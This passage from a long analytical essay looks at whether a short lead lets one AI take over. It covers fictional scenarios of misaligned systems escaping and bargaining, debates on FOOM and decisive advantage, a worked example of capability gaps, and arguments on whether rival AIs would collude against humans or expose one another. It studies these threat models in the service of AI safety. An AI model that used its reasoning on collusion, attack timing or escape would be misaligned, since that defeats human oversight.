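| Elara-3 regains the lead for the United States | Partly, because Elaris starts from a strong position | Easier alignment and a more capable government |
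| Three AIs divide space | No, since AI 2027 has a similar deal with one American company | Agent-4's resistance, which makes it a third party |

If OpenBrain had its old lead and everything else stayed the same, Agent-4 could still escape to China, but the government would have no comparable model to test or replace it. If the rivals were close behind and Agent-4 did not resist, the plot would probably be much closer to AI 2027's slowdown ending, with Elara-3 in place of OpenBrain's safer models.

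The assumption that alignment is easier matters most to whether people do well in this scenario. Veld reasons that having more companies at the front makes it more likely that at least one succeeds at alignment, though it also creates more chances for a dangerous failure. He says that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project. One more pessimistic reader doubted that Elara-3 would be so well aligned. If it were misaligned too, the three systems could still bargain with each other, but none would represent people's interests.

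Veld thinks an aligned competitor is at a disadvantage because it needs permission, as may also be true in Clymer's story, and because its training discourages it from causing harm. Agent-4 can help criminals so that governments come to need it, which Elara-3 would not do on its own. Elara-3's advantage is that it tells the truth, which is easier to keep consistent than a lie, and people who recognize that it is truthful can give it their computers. Veld thinks Agent-4 and Deep-2 would eventually have taken over if Elara-3 had overtaken them later. Elara-3 regains the lead within about a month, and by then it has the computing power of all three American companies. The competitors help first by producing a trustworthy model and then by ceasing to compete.

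The AI Futures Project's later *AI 2040* (2026) gives competition a more deliberate role. It recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan has several companies in several countries advancing slowly under a verified agreement instead of racing in secret.

### A familiar ending

Veld was surprised that his story ended so much like the slowdown ending of AI 2027, since the middle is very different. He first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which Consensus-1 enforced a treaty protecting many nations' interests. Both "ran into various problems," which he does not describe. He writes that he took the idea of Consensus-1 from AI 2027 and does not know whether the resemblance comes from his lack of imagination or from "some genuinely interesting feature of reality."

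The AIs need an enforcer, which is a reason to expect something like Consensus-1. Veld compares it to a government that people accept so that their neighbors cannot rob them. But his scenario's resemblance to AI 2027 is weak evidence that real AI systems would find this solution, because he already knew of it and two people who had worked on AI 2027 were helping him choose what happened. The abandoned drafts would be more informative if he had explained what went wrong in them.

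Veld chose the peaceful ending, in which the deal holds, largely because it was easier to model. He writes in a note that the deal could plausibly have collapsed, in which case Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have attempted a takeover and a world war would have followed. He finds it hard to say which outcome is more likely. The scenario is therefore not evidence that closely matched AI systems will usually make peace.

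### Many escaped systems at once

Another variation on AI 2027 has far more agents. Alvin Ånestrand, who is not part of the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* in May 2025. It departs from the original in mid-2026, when somebody releases the weights of a model that can pay for computing power and copy itself without human control. By November 2026, about 100,000 of these "rogue" AIs are running. About 70% exist to earn money, often for the people who launched them, and 20% carry out cyberwarfare for states. Another 7% have miscellaneous goals, and 3% have destructive ones.

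None of the rogue AIs comes close to taking over. They are weaker than the AI companies' own models, have too little computing power to improve themselves much, and have no common purpose. Governments cannot remove them all without closing most data centers, so they concentrate on the most harmful. In early 2027, cloud company employees and others get Agent-2's weights and sell access to them. Most of the rogues switch to the better model, and they grow to about a million. OpenBrain's competitors also get Agent-2, which cuts OpenBrain's lead to two months. The model's size limits its spread, and Ånestrand expects no more than a few million copies.

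A crowd of weaker systems does not necessarily restrain a much stronger one. In the preparatory piece *What if Agent 4 breaks out* (2025), Ånestrand explained that he could keep most of AI 2027's events while the rogue AIs were weak, but not after Agent-4 escaped in October 2027, because it is "too smart." In his planned story, Agent-4 hides while building Agent-5 outside OpenBrain's data centers, and OpenBrain sends modified copies of Agent-4 to hunt it down.

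In the published timeline, constant trouble from rogue AIs sustains the political will to cooperate, and the threat from Agent-4 brings the United States and China together earlier than in AI 2027. The world ends up as two "half-worlds" of balanced power, which expand into the solar system under a treaty overseen by superintelligent AI. Power is more evenly divided than under Veld's American-led world government, but a superintelligence again keeps the peace. Ånestrand also started from AI 2027, so his ending is only slightly better evidence than Veld's that rival powers would need a superintelligence to do this.

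## Whether a lead of a few months can decide the outcome

Most of these stories give the front-runner's lead in months, but a takeover depends on how much more the leading system can do than anything its opponents have. A lead of four months decides the outcome only if AI improves enough in that time for the leading system to overpower everyone else, and only if it acts before the others catch up. Writers on AI were arguing about whether that could happen long before AI companies with comparable models existed.

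### Could one project outgrow everybody else?

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length about whether a short lead could be decisive in 2008, on the blog Overcoming Bias. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single AI would suddenly, and without warning, go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson, an economist who had spent nine years as a computer researcher, put the chance below 1%, and he thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

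Hanson's opening example was an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns tools that are good for improving one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But these tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that this was because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

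Yudkowsky thought the example left out the main thing, because Engelbart's tools improved but the brains that designed them did not. An AI able to redesign itself would be improving the designer, so each gain would make the next one easier to find. He expected the process to fizzle out below some threshold and the AI to "FOOM" above it. He expected the FOOM to take weeks or hours, according to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of the two men's predictions.

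Self-improvement explains why progress might be fast, but not why it would stay inside one project. Yudkowsky argued that AI systems with different designs would find it very hard to trade what they had learned. Two AIs that had each formed their own concept of an apple would, in effect, be thinking in different languages. An AI could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to a system with different code, so most of the benefit would stay with that AI and compound. Hanson replied that new technologies start out with many designs and then converge. Once the designs share standards, groups that pool their improvements usually beat groups that start from scratch alone. He also thought an AI would need a huge stock of inherited human knowledge, which no small team could produce.

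The systems that companies have built since then support Hanson on several of these points. Large language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, the leading ones are broadly similar in design, and companies often copy one another's methods. But Yudkowsky's point about trading partly holds. A company cannot lift a skill out of a competitor's model and put it into its own, so it has to train the skill again or steal the whole model.

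The estimates of 1% and 10% also apply less directly to the recent stories, because Hanson was judging a small project that nobody had noticed. OpenBrain, in AI 2027, has a fifth of the world's AI computing power and the President's attention, so it doesn't need to outgrow the world from a small start. But a front-runner that everyone is watching cannot count on surprise. When Yudkowsky said that his argument would still hold if FOOM took two years, Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

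### An argument that its author took back

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used earlier technology races to get some idea of how far apart competitors tend to be. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, although it had spies inside the American project. The first American satellite followed the first Soviet one by less than four months. An intelligence explosion that lasted a few weeks could easily begin and end within gaps like these.

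None of those leads gave anyone control of the world. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and the Soviet Union still became a superpower, partly because the Americans did not try to use their monopoly for conquest. A decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, is an ability, and a government or an AI may have it without using it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, argued in 2019 that a lead could be decisive even if AI progress was gradual and spread over many companies. He assumed a "soft takeoff", meaning something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that since industrialization began, 30 years of technological progress had often been enough for one great power to defeat the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, the best naval fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. At the speed he assumed,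 the necessary lead should shrink from 30 years to between 0.3 and 3 years. Technology companies quite often have leads of that size. So if one AI company could keep such a lead for a few years, it might be able to take over.

A few months later he realized that keeping the lead was much harder than he had assumed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused two measures of a lead, the number of ideas the leader has that the follower lacks and the time the follower needs to acquire them. He compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

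The leader's best case is one in which each developer relies entirely on its own research. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, that research speeds up its competitor by the same amount. The gap in capability then grows only slightly while both developers progress much faster, so the competitor needs far less time to reach the leader's current level.

Suppose a company is three years ahead of its competitors, progress everywhere speeds up tenfold, and the company's private stock of ideas grows by half. Its competitors now need only about five months to catch up, but the lead the company would need to take over has also shrunk, from 30 years to three. The company had a tenth of the necessary lead before the speed-up and has about a seventh now, so it is hardly any closer to being able to take over.

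Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong and that nearly the opposite was true, with a decisive advantage becoming less likely the more widely a takeoff is distributed. He made a large exception for a takeoff lasting several years in which a single corporation does about 30% of the strategically important research at the start. He thought that would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. AI 2027 and Clymer's story both go well beyond that share. Their leading companies do most of the relevant research with their own AI and share little of it, so almost none of their progress comes from research that their competitors can also use.

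One reader of *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* asked whether the ability to take over depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo agreed that a model built that way would probably be better. The front-runner would also do better in such a model, because its lead in ideas can grow without limit even if its lead in time does not.

### When each improvement comes sooner than the last

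How fast the gap between the leader and its rivals grows depends on whether AI research done by AI speeds up or runs out of easy discoveries. For the research organization Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) examined this question in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, which considers the case where AI systems keep finding better algorithms without waiting for more chips.

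Better AI does more research in a month, but each further improvement takes more research to find. The result depends on which grows faster. Suppose that doubling the AI's ability doubles the amount of research it does. If the next doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the last, the pace stays constant. If it takes three times as much, progress slows. If it takes only 1.6 times as much, the next doubling takes 80% as long as the last, and the one after that comes sooner still. Eth and Davidson conclude, from evidence on how much past research effort has improved AI algorithms, that AI's research output could grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding improvements.

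That evidence comes from human researchers who had a growing supply of chips. It may not hold for millions of AI researchers who share a fixed supply, and the ratio between the two effects could change as the easier discoveries run out. So the finding makes an accelerating explosion a serious possibility but doesn't establish how long one would last.

How long it lasts depends on how far software can improve before reaching a limit, and very little is known about that. Another Forethought analysis, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, uses guesses from people its author interviewed about how far AI might surpass the human brain in efficiency. In a comment, he called the resulting limits especially speculative. He also accepted the criticism that the true uncertainty was far wider than the range in his simulations, and that a wider range would make really dramatic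 explosions more likely. A worked example shows that a higher limit helps a front-runner a great deal.

### Four months, worked through

The numbers here are an illustration, not a forecast, but the starting rate is real. It comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, which reported on November 20, 2026 that the time horizon of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. METR mostly uses software tasks, and treating a doubling of the time horizon as a doubling of "ability" is a simplification.

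If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, a developer with a lead of L months is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/3.6) throughout the race. That factor is 1.2 for a lead of one month, 2.2 for four months and 3.8 for seven months.

Suppose that the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 18 months (3.6 divided by 0.2). No real system can follow that curve to the end, but one might follow it for a while. After t months, the leader's ability has grown by a factor of about (18/(18 − t))^3.1. A follower on the same curve L months later is behind by a factor of about ((18 − t + L)/(18 − t))^3.1.

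For a lead of four months, this comes to 2.2 at month 4, about the same as under steady growth. It rises to 4.9 at month 12 and about 150 at month 17, although the follower stays four months behind the whole time. This matches Kokotajlo's analogy of two cars whose engines get stronger the faster they go.

A limit on software improvement changes how the race ends. Suppose the limit is 1,000 times the starting level. The leader reaches it just after month 16 and stops improving, while the follower keeps accelerating.

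| Leader's advantage over a follower that is | 1 month behind | 4 months behind | 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling, at any time | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Accelerating, month 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 11 |
| Accelerating without a ceiling, month 17 | 8.6 | 150 | 640 |
| With a ceiling of 1,000, when the leader reaches it | 3.6 | 32 | 110 |
| With a ceiling of 1,000, month 18 | 1 | 9.4 | 53 |
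| With a ceiling of 1,000, month 20 | 1 | 1.1 | 19 |

A leader four months ahead is more than ten times as capable as its follower from about the middle of month 15 until nearly the end of month 18, so it has roughly three and a half months to do something irreversible. A seven-month lead extends this period to about nine months. A leader only one month ahead is always less than four times as capable as its follower.

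Raising the ceiling to 10,000 extends the four-month leader's tenfold advantage from three and a half months to nearly six, and raises its greatest advantage from 32-fold to about 180-fold. The one-month leader's advantage still falls just short of tenfold. In this example, a close race stays fairly close even during an intelligence explosion, but the outcome with a lead of four to seven months depends on the ceiling, which nobody can estimate well.

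The example also shows that a lead is most valuable shortly before the ceiling, because nearly all of the advantage appears in the last few months. For most of the first year, the leader is only a few times better than its competitors, and an observer might reasonably conclude that nobody was pulling away. Clymer's U3 is near the ceiling in the spring of 2026, with a large advantage that is about to shrink. An AI at that point would need to know roughly where the ceiling was to tell whether waiting another month would strengthen or weaken its position.

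### What would shorten the lead or make it worth less

The example assumes that the follower gets no help from the leader. But information leaks when staff change jobs, companies publish research, and competitors study products that anyone can buy. In 2008 Hanson listed leaks and shared standards among the things that keep the winner of a race close to the others. He thought they explained why farming and industry spread to many peoples, while one form of life seems to have eliminated all others.

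But Kokotajlo pointed out that leaks depend largely on people, who do not speed up when the research does. If an engineer takes two months to change jobs and explain a method to new colleagues, AI may improve only slightly in that time today, but advance by several generations of models during an intelligence explosion. A company can also use its best system internally and sell only a weaker one, as OpenEye and OpenBrain do, so that competitors have less to study. Ordinary leaks therefore probably matter most early in the race, when the lead is not worth very much.

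Theft of the weights is different, because the thief gets all of the leader's progress at once. In the example, a follower four months behind that stole the leader's model at month 17 would improve by a factor of 150 on the day it got the model running. As the leader pulls away, the theft becomes more valuable and the leader has more reason to guard against it. The thief still needs enough chips to run many copies of the model, and a misaligned model may not do what its new owner wants.

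Chips limit the leader as well. The bottlenecks Eth and Davidson consider include the months it takes to train an AI system from scratch and the compute-heavy experiments often needed to improve algorithms. They find possible ways around both, which could still allow a runaway feedback loop. For example, a company might keep improving a model it has already trained instead of starting again. If the workarounds fail, a company with a million AI researchers would have to leave most of them idle until computing power was free for their experiments.

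A speaker on Epoch After Hours, a podcast from Epoch AI, used an assembly line to argue that adding researchers cannot speed up progress without limit. More engineers will improve the line faster, but there is a limit to how much any number of them can improve it in five minutes. Likewise, a trillion copies of GPT-3, an early language model, could not have produced rapid progress in AI research, because no copy could do the research. The takeover stories don't depend on unlimited speed, but the argument does suggest that the last doublings before any ceiling would take longer than the simple curve implies, and those doublings give the leader most of its advantage.

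Bottlenecks of this kind slow both the leader and the follower, so they don't change the lead in months, but they reduce the advantage that each month gives. If slow training runs held the doubling time at 3.6 months, a four-month lead would always be a 2.2-fold advantage.

Once software stops improving, the number of copies each side can run matters more, and that number depends on chips. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power, and the American companies trailing it have 50% between them. If they all reached the same software limit, the trailing companies could together run two and a half times as many equally able systems as OpenBrain. A leader that intends to win by intelligence alone has to do so before its rivals reach that limit.

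Finally, weapons and robots need physical work, which does not speed up along with thinking. If a project requires four months of thinking at human speed and then four months of experiments, an AI that thinks 10 times as fast as people finishes it in 4.4 months. An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast finishes it in almost exactly four months, only 12 days sooner. A much better thinker would also choose better experiments and might replace some of them with simulations, as U3 does. But a leader with three and a half months to act cannot use a plan that needs four months of unavoidable laboratory work, unless it starts before its advantage peaks.

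### The gaps at the end of 2026

The gap between the leading American developers is too small, and changes too often, for a single figure in months to mean much. A company that has just released a model looks further ahead than one that is about to, so part of any difference depends on when it is measured. At METR's rate of progress, a one-month lead corresponds to a factor of 1.2 in time horizon, and a 20% difference is hard to establish with any set of test tasks. Of the scenarios discussed so far, Veld's starting point, with three American companies a month apart, best matches the public record.

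Chinese models are further behind. Epoch AI puts their average lag since 2023 at seven months, meaning that an American model had typically matched the best Chinese model's performance seven months earlier. This average does not show the gap in ability, which also depends on how fast models improve. When ability doubled every seven months, a seven-month lag meant that the Chinese model was half as able. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag means that it is about a quarter as able. The gap in ability could therefore have grown even if the lag in months stayed the same.

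The gap between closed and open models is currently much the same as the gap between American and Chinese models, because the best models with downloadable weights are Chinese. It also matters separately for takeover stories, because when a developer publishes its weights, everyone with enough chips reaches the same level that day. A front-runner then has many possible opponents that far behind it, not only one or two companies.

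All these comparisons leave out the companies' unreleased models, and the public cannot tell how much stronger those are. If one company holds back its best model for four months while its competitor releases immediately, the two may look equal when the first is four months ahead. If both wait equally long, the public comparison is roughly accurate but out of date.

METR's measurements show that a lead of a few months can currently mean a large gap in capability. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours, on newer and harder tasks. METR also found that models were becoming harder to measure, so outsiders are more likely to miss it if one company gets far ahead.

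The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in the same month, in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one of the leading companies. The size of that speed-up matters less to the company's lead than whether other companies have one too. If everyone's research goes twice as fast, the follower stays roughly as many months behind, or gets closer if much of the progress is public. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's research runs at 25 times the human pace and DeepCent's at 10. Each month, OpenBrain therefore makes 15 more months of ordinary progress than DeepCent, which DeepCent would need another month and a half to make up. The best early sign that a lead is about to grow would be that AI speeds up research more at one company than at others, but companies have good commercial reasons not to publish those figures.

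### A better score is not an army

A model that can complete software tasks twice as long as those its competitor can complete is not necessarily twice as powerful. Benchmarks measure what a system can do when someone gives it a task, a computer and permission to act. Taking over the world also requires electricity, factories, soldiers or robots, and other people's cooperation, and benchmarks don't measure the ability to get these. If the leader can't get them, the gap in power may be much smaller than the gap in scores. But if there is some skill, such as breaking into computers, at which being slightly better than the defender means winning nearly every time, the gap in power may be much larger.

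Hanson suggested that something able to take over the world would have to do roughly as much as billions of people can, or about ten orders of magnitude more than one person. In a world that already has many capable AI systems, it would have to beat those as well. By that measure, a 32-fold or even 150-fold advantage over the nearest competitor seems small. But the leader only has to win particular contests, one after another, rather than outproduce everybody at once. Kokotajlo's example of obsolete warships shows that a moderate lead in the right technology can make a much larger force useless.

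A podcast episode by Luisa Rodriguez explains why an AI lead might not let one country dominate another that has nuclear weapons. Her two guests think that AI may improve a country's ability to destroy an enemy's arsenal in a surprise attack, but that near-certain success would remain extremely hard to achieve. No one can rehearse such an attack on the real target. Even an attack that destroyed 95% of a country's 300 warheads would leave it 15 to fire, so the decision whether to attack would be much the same as it is now. Such strikes cannot reach bunkers 700 meters underground, however precisely AI aims them. The networks that connect leaders to the weapons are more vulnerable, and cyberattacks on them may be the most plausible approach.

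This is strong evidence that a government with a four-month lead could not give orders to its rivals. It is weaker evidence about a misaligned AI, which might not mind losing cities. U3 accepts a nuclear exchange, and its plan works as long as enough of its own bases survive. But such an AI still needs chips, power stations and machines to repair them, so it may lose more than it gains from an attack that destroys them. The AIs in Veld's scenario never get into any country's nuclear command system, and they end up bargaining.

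In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected gradual progress, could imagine a major world power pulling far enough ahead to win a war, but not a corporation. Kokotajlo answers that he pictures a corporation taking over the American government rather than fighting it, through "tech-enhanced lobbying, activism, and maybe some skullduggery". Small groups have often gained control of large ones this way. He usually pictures an AI having already taken over the corporation, so the AI would gain control of the government's existing army.

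Agent-5 takes this route in AI 2027, gaining power by advising officials. The route requires a smaller advantage than a war would, since the AI only has to be more persuasive and more useful than officials' other sources of advice. It is also slower, because officials take months to trust an adviser and years to put it in charge of factories. An AI with a temporary lead would have to win them over before a competitor offered an equally good adviser. In the worked example, a follower four months behind would have one by month 20.

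## Whether rival AIs, companies and states would stop the leader

An AI that is far ahead for a few months still has to take over before anyone stops it. Other AI systems, the companies that run them, or a government using hackers or missiles might try to stop it. The rivals in the stories of U3 and Sable fail to act in time, while the strongest rival in AI 2027 joins the takeover.

Researchers were arguing about whether rival AIs would join a takeover well before 2025, because several proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on AI systems to watch one another. A close race between companies gives people little protection if the companies' AIs would usually collude, but if they wouldn't, each extra competitor adds an AI that might report a takeover attempt.

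### A city of sociopaths

In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a city of sociopaths that a few children supposedly govern. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, which suits the children. The children also own a chest of treasure and reward anyone who informs on a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this arrangement to last only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

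The comparison assumes that every capable AI is misaligned, since everyone in the city except the children is a sociopath. An AI that cared about people would inform on the others without a reward. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect anyone to have such an AI, because they think nobody knows how to build one. Clymer and Veld both include AIs that care about people in their stories.

It also assumes that the sociopaths are strong enough to take the treasure. While people control the electricity and the chips, an AI risks a lot by plotting and can gain something by informing on other AIs. The city is therefore more like the end of a takeover than the beginning. U3 spends its first months while people still have that control, when one accusation that they believed could have stopped it.

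The argument also assumes that each AI values a share of everything more than anything people would pay for information. Yudkowsky and Soares think the temptation would be greatest when people use AIs to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. They compare this to asking the sociopaths to complete a ritual that makes the children rulers forever and leaves the sociopaths a pittance. Misaligned AIs would never get another chance, so they would look especially hard for allies as the work neared its end. A competitor about to build a safe superintelligence could create the same pressure, because every misaligned system elsewhere would have a reason to unite against it, as Agent-4 and Deep-1 do in Veld's scenario.

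Finally, the AIs have to be able to trust each other. Yudkowsky argues in point 34 of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, that people cannot take part in agreements between superintelligences, partly because people cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He thinks the natural outcome with humanity and 20 superintelligences that have different goals is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

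Point 35 concerns plans to play AIs off against each other. Yudkowsky imagines one AI that designs tiny machines and secretly wants staples, and another that checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. Without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. A checker able to verify that commitment has a reason to approve them, so the two AIs behave like one agent even though their goals have nothing in common.

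Yudkowsky notes that the need to verify such a commitment rules out this kind of deal for AIs of merely human-level intelligence. There may therefore be a period in which AIs are already dangerous but cannot yet make one. The argument is strongest for systems like Agent-5 and doesn't establish much about the first model that can escape from its developer.

### Enemies who divide a country between them

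In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis accepts that superintelligences might verify each other's code, or predict each other well enough to cooperate without communicating. But he doesn't think they would need these abilities to ally against humans. He points to oligarchs who hate each other but exploit the same population, and to rival colonial powers with a long history of war that agreed on how to divide other people's land.

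His explanation is that powerful parties communicate with each other faster and more often than they do with weak ones. He tells the story of a member of a pre-industrial tribe who tries to play two colonizing nations off against each other. The tribesman makes one nation a good offer to help it trap the other. The nations feel no loyalty to each other, but they meet far more often than either meets him. At one of those meetings, his supposed ally hints at the offer to win a small point. The other nation becomes suspicious, which makes the trap less valuable, and eventually makes a counteroffer that the tribesman could never match.

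This needs frequent contact but no advanced decision theory. Two models in separate companies' data centers may have less contact with each other than with their own companies' staff, though that is changing as companies use AI agents to negotiate with and buy from other companies' agents. The colonial record is also more mixed than the story suggests. Britain and France both fought in North America alongside Native allies because each needed local help against the other. Those allies mostly lost their land eventually, but the rivalry gave them bargaining power for decades. A similar delay might be all that people needed in an AI takeover.

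A commenter on Ruthenis's post objected that he had left out the partly aligned AIs. The commenter argued that these would tend to form a coalition because they share some concern for humanity. The misaligned AIs, which share nothing, would then have to form a coalition of convenience against them. The commenter compared this to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. Veld's later scenario has a similar split, with Elara-3 on one side and Agent-4 and Deep-2 on the other.

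### Conditions that make collusion hard

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks the belief that AIs will inevitably collude has drawn attention away from a promising way to make AI safe. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, his 2025 restatement of an older argument, lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposite conditions that disrupt it. These conditions can also be used to test a takeover story, and the last column of the table applies them to Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 in AI 2027's race ending.

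| Condition | Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | Few | Many | Two |
| Effect of one defector | Small | Enough to ruin the plan | Large, since either could warn its government |
| Similarity | Shared history and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Partly shared history, because DeepCent built on a stolen OpenBrain model |
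| Communication | Free | Limited to a few channels | Apparently free enough to reach a deal |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | Made once, with little visible | Repeated over more than a year |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Yes | No | Yes, DeepCent-2 understands what Agent-5 is doing |

Nearly everything favors a deal between these two systems. The exception could have saved people only if one of the systems had wanted to warn them.

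Drexler proposes creating the favorable conditions deliberately, by dividing large tasks among many specialized systems. Some systems compete to suggest plans, and others look for faults in them. People choose a plan, and further systems carry out the work or monitor it. Each system sees only what it needs for its own job and does not remember earlier jobs. A system that keeps quiet about a bad plan it is reviewing can't know whether the next reviewer will do the same. To refute the claim that superintelligent systems will always collude, Drexler needs only one practical arrangement in which they don't.

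When Drexler made this case on LessWrong in 2022, Yudkowsky replied that if 20 entities much smarter than you can all do better by cooperating, it takes some hubris to think you can prevent it. Drexler answered that dismissing a promising approach requires something closer to a theorem. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof, and he agreed that some possible sets of superintelligences would fail to cooperate. He could also believe that people might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but he asked how anyone would use those systems to stop a stronger one from destroying the world six months later.

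In reply, Drexler proposed using them for engineering, planning and simulated attacks, so that defenses would be in place before the stronger systems arrived. By the end, the two disagreed less about collusion than about how much time there would be. Drexler's plan might work if a company has years between the first useful systems and the first overwhelming one. In a close race, the company might have only months, and its competitors would have to refrain from building the overwhelming system in the meantime.

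A race between companies also produces only some of Drexler's conditions. It increases the number of systems and may make them more varied, but it doesn't limit what they can say to each other or what they can learn about the overall situation. Companies that sell general-purpose agents with long memories and internet access are making both easier.

### An AI with enemies on every side

Another argument against lasting collusion also assumes that most AIs will be misaligned. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and one that wants to fill it with pencils threaten each other as well as humanity. A later version of the paperclip AI is also a threat to the earlier one if retraining has changed its goals. The longer an AI waits, the less likely it is to win in the end, because each new system is another possible winner.

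A simple model illustrates the dilemma between acting now and waiting. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of defeating humanity today and, if it succeeds, must then win against every other AI on equal terms. Its overall chance of winning is its chance against humanity divided by the number of AIs. If its chance against humanity doubles every year while the number of AIs grows by half each year, the AI should wait. After about six and a half years it is sure to beat humanity, but there are about 15 AIs, so its overall chance is roughly 7%.

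With the two growth rates reversed, the overall chance of success falls by a quarter every year. The AI's best option is then to attack immediately, with a 1% chance of success. Weak, slowly improving systems would have the strongest reason to attack early, and people would see a series of failed attacks. They would probably respond by tightening security and restricting AI, which would make a later attempt harder for a more capable system.

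Clymer's story includes misaligned systems that have other goals and are falling behind U3. By this reasoning they should have tried to attack, but the story has no failed attacks of this kind. Ånestrand's timeline comes closer to what the reasoning predicts, since constant trouble from rogue AIs keeps governments willing to cooperate.

Yudkowsky and others who took his side in the 2022 discussion rejected the model's assumption that the AIs must fight until one is left. Two AIs with unrelated goals would both rather get rid of humanity and toss a coin for the universe than have people switch both of them off. They could also divide it, since an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible is better off with half the galaxies than with none. Only AIs with exactly opposite goals would have nothing to gain from a deal.

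That is a good answer to the claim that misaligned AIs can never cooperate, but it doesn't show that they would cooperate against people. A critic in the discussion pointed out that with two AIs and humanity there are three possible alliances, and in two of them an AI sides with people against the other AI. As long as people have something an AI needs, such as chips, it may do better by allying with them. The critic also expected any alliance between AIs to last only until one of them was strong enough to break it.

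### Who keeps the bargain afterward

Suppose that two AIs work together until humanity has lost, and each then has a 50% chance of winning the contest between them. If one attacks its partner early, the attacker's chance rises to 51% and the partner's falls to 10%. If both attack early, people notice, and each has only a 20% chance. Attacking early improves an AI's chance whatever its partner does, from 50% to 51% if the partner waits and from 10% to 20% if the partner attacks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because two AIs that reason this way get 20% each when they could have had 50%.

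If attacking carries a penalty of more than one percentage point, for example because the partner can expose the attacker, an AI that trusts its partner should wait. But if the penalty is less than ten points, an AI that expects an attack should still attack first. If the penalty is between one and ten points, both peace and war are stable, and the outcome depends on what each AI expects the other to do.

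The weaker AI can protect itself during the conspiracy by threatening to expose the stronger one, but this threat disappears once the takeover succeeds, because there are no longer people to tell and the stronger AI no longer needs a partner. A weaker AI that foresees this has little reason to join. If it thinks its partner has only a one in ten chance of keeping a promise to share the universe equally, its expected share from that promise is 5%.

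For an AI that wants as much as possible, 5% of the universe is still far more than anything on Earth. Ruthenis makes a similar point about an AI that gets paperclips from people while others offer it galaxies. An AI with more modest wants might prefer a safe place on Earth, if it believed that people would keep their word to a system they knew was misaligned. People also have trouble making their promises credible, and they haven't done much to fix this.

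AIs that could bind themselves would not face this choice. Ruthenis suggests that they could build a successor whose goals combine theirs and hand everything over to it. He admits that each might try to corrupt the successor while building it, but thinks they could still cooperate, since people sometimes do so through treaties. AI 2027 uses this idea for Consensus-1, and Veld uses it for the bargain between Agent-4, Deep-2 and Elara-3.

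Building such a successor takes time, factories and great technical ability. The scenarios are consistent with this, because the bargains come late and involve systems far beyond human ability. AI systems that conspired in the first weeks after an escape would have to rely on promises. They could therefore be poor allies at first and become good ones later in a takeover, which makes the early months the best time for a rival AI to expose the leader.

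### How current models treat one another

Researchers can't test superintelligences, but in 2025 and 2026 they ran many experiments, including prisoner's dilemma games, on how existing models behave toward each other.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of ten rounds. Each player gets three points if both cooperate and one point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five points and the other player gets none. The models played against one another and against fixed strategies, such as copying the opponent's last move.

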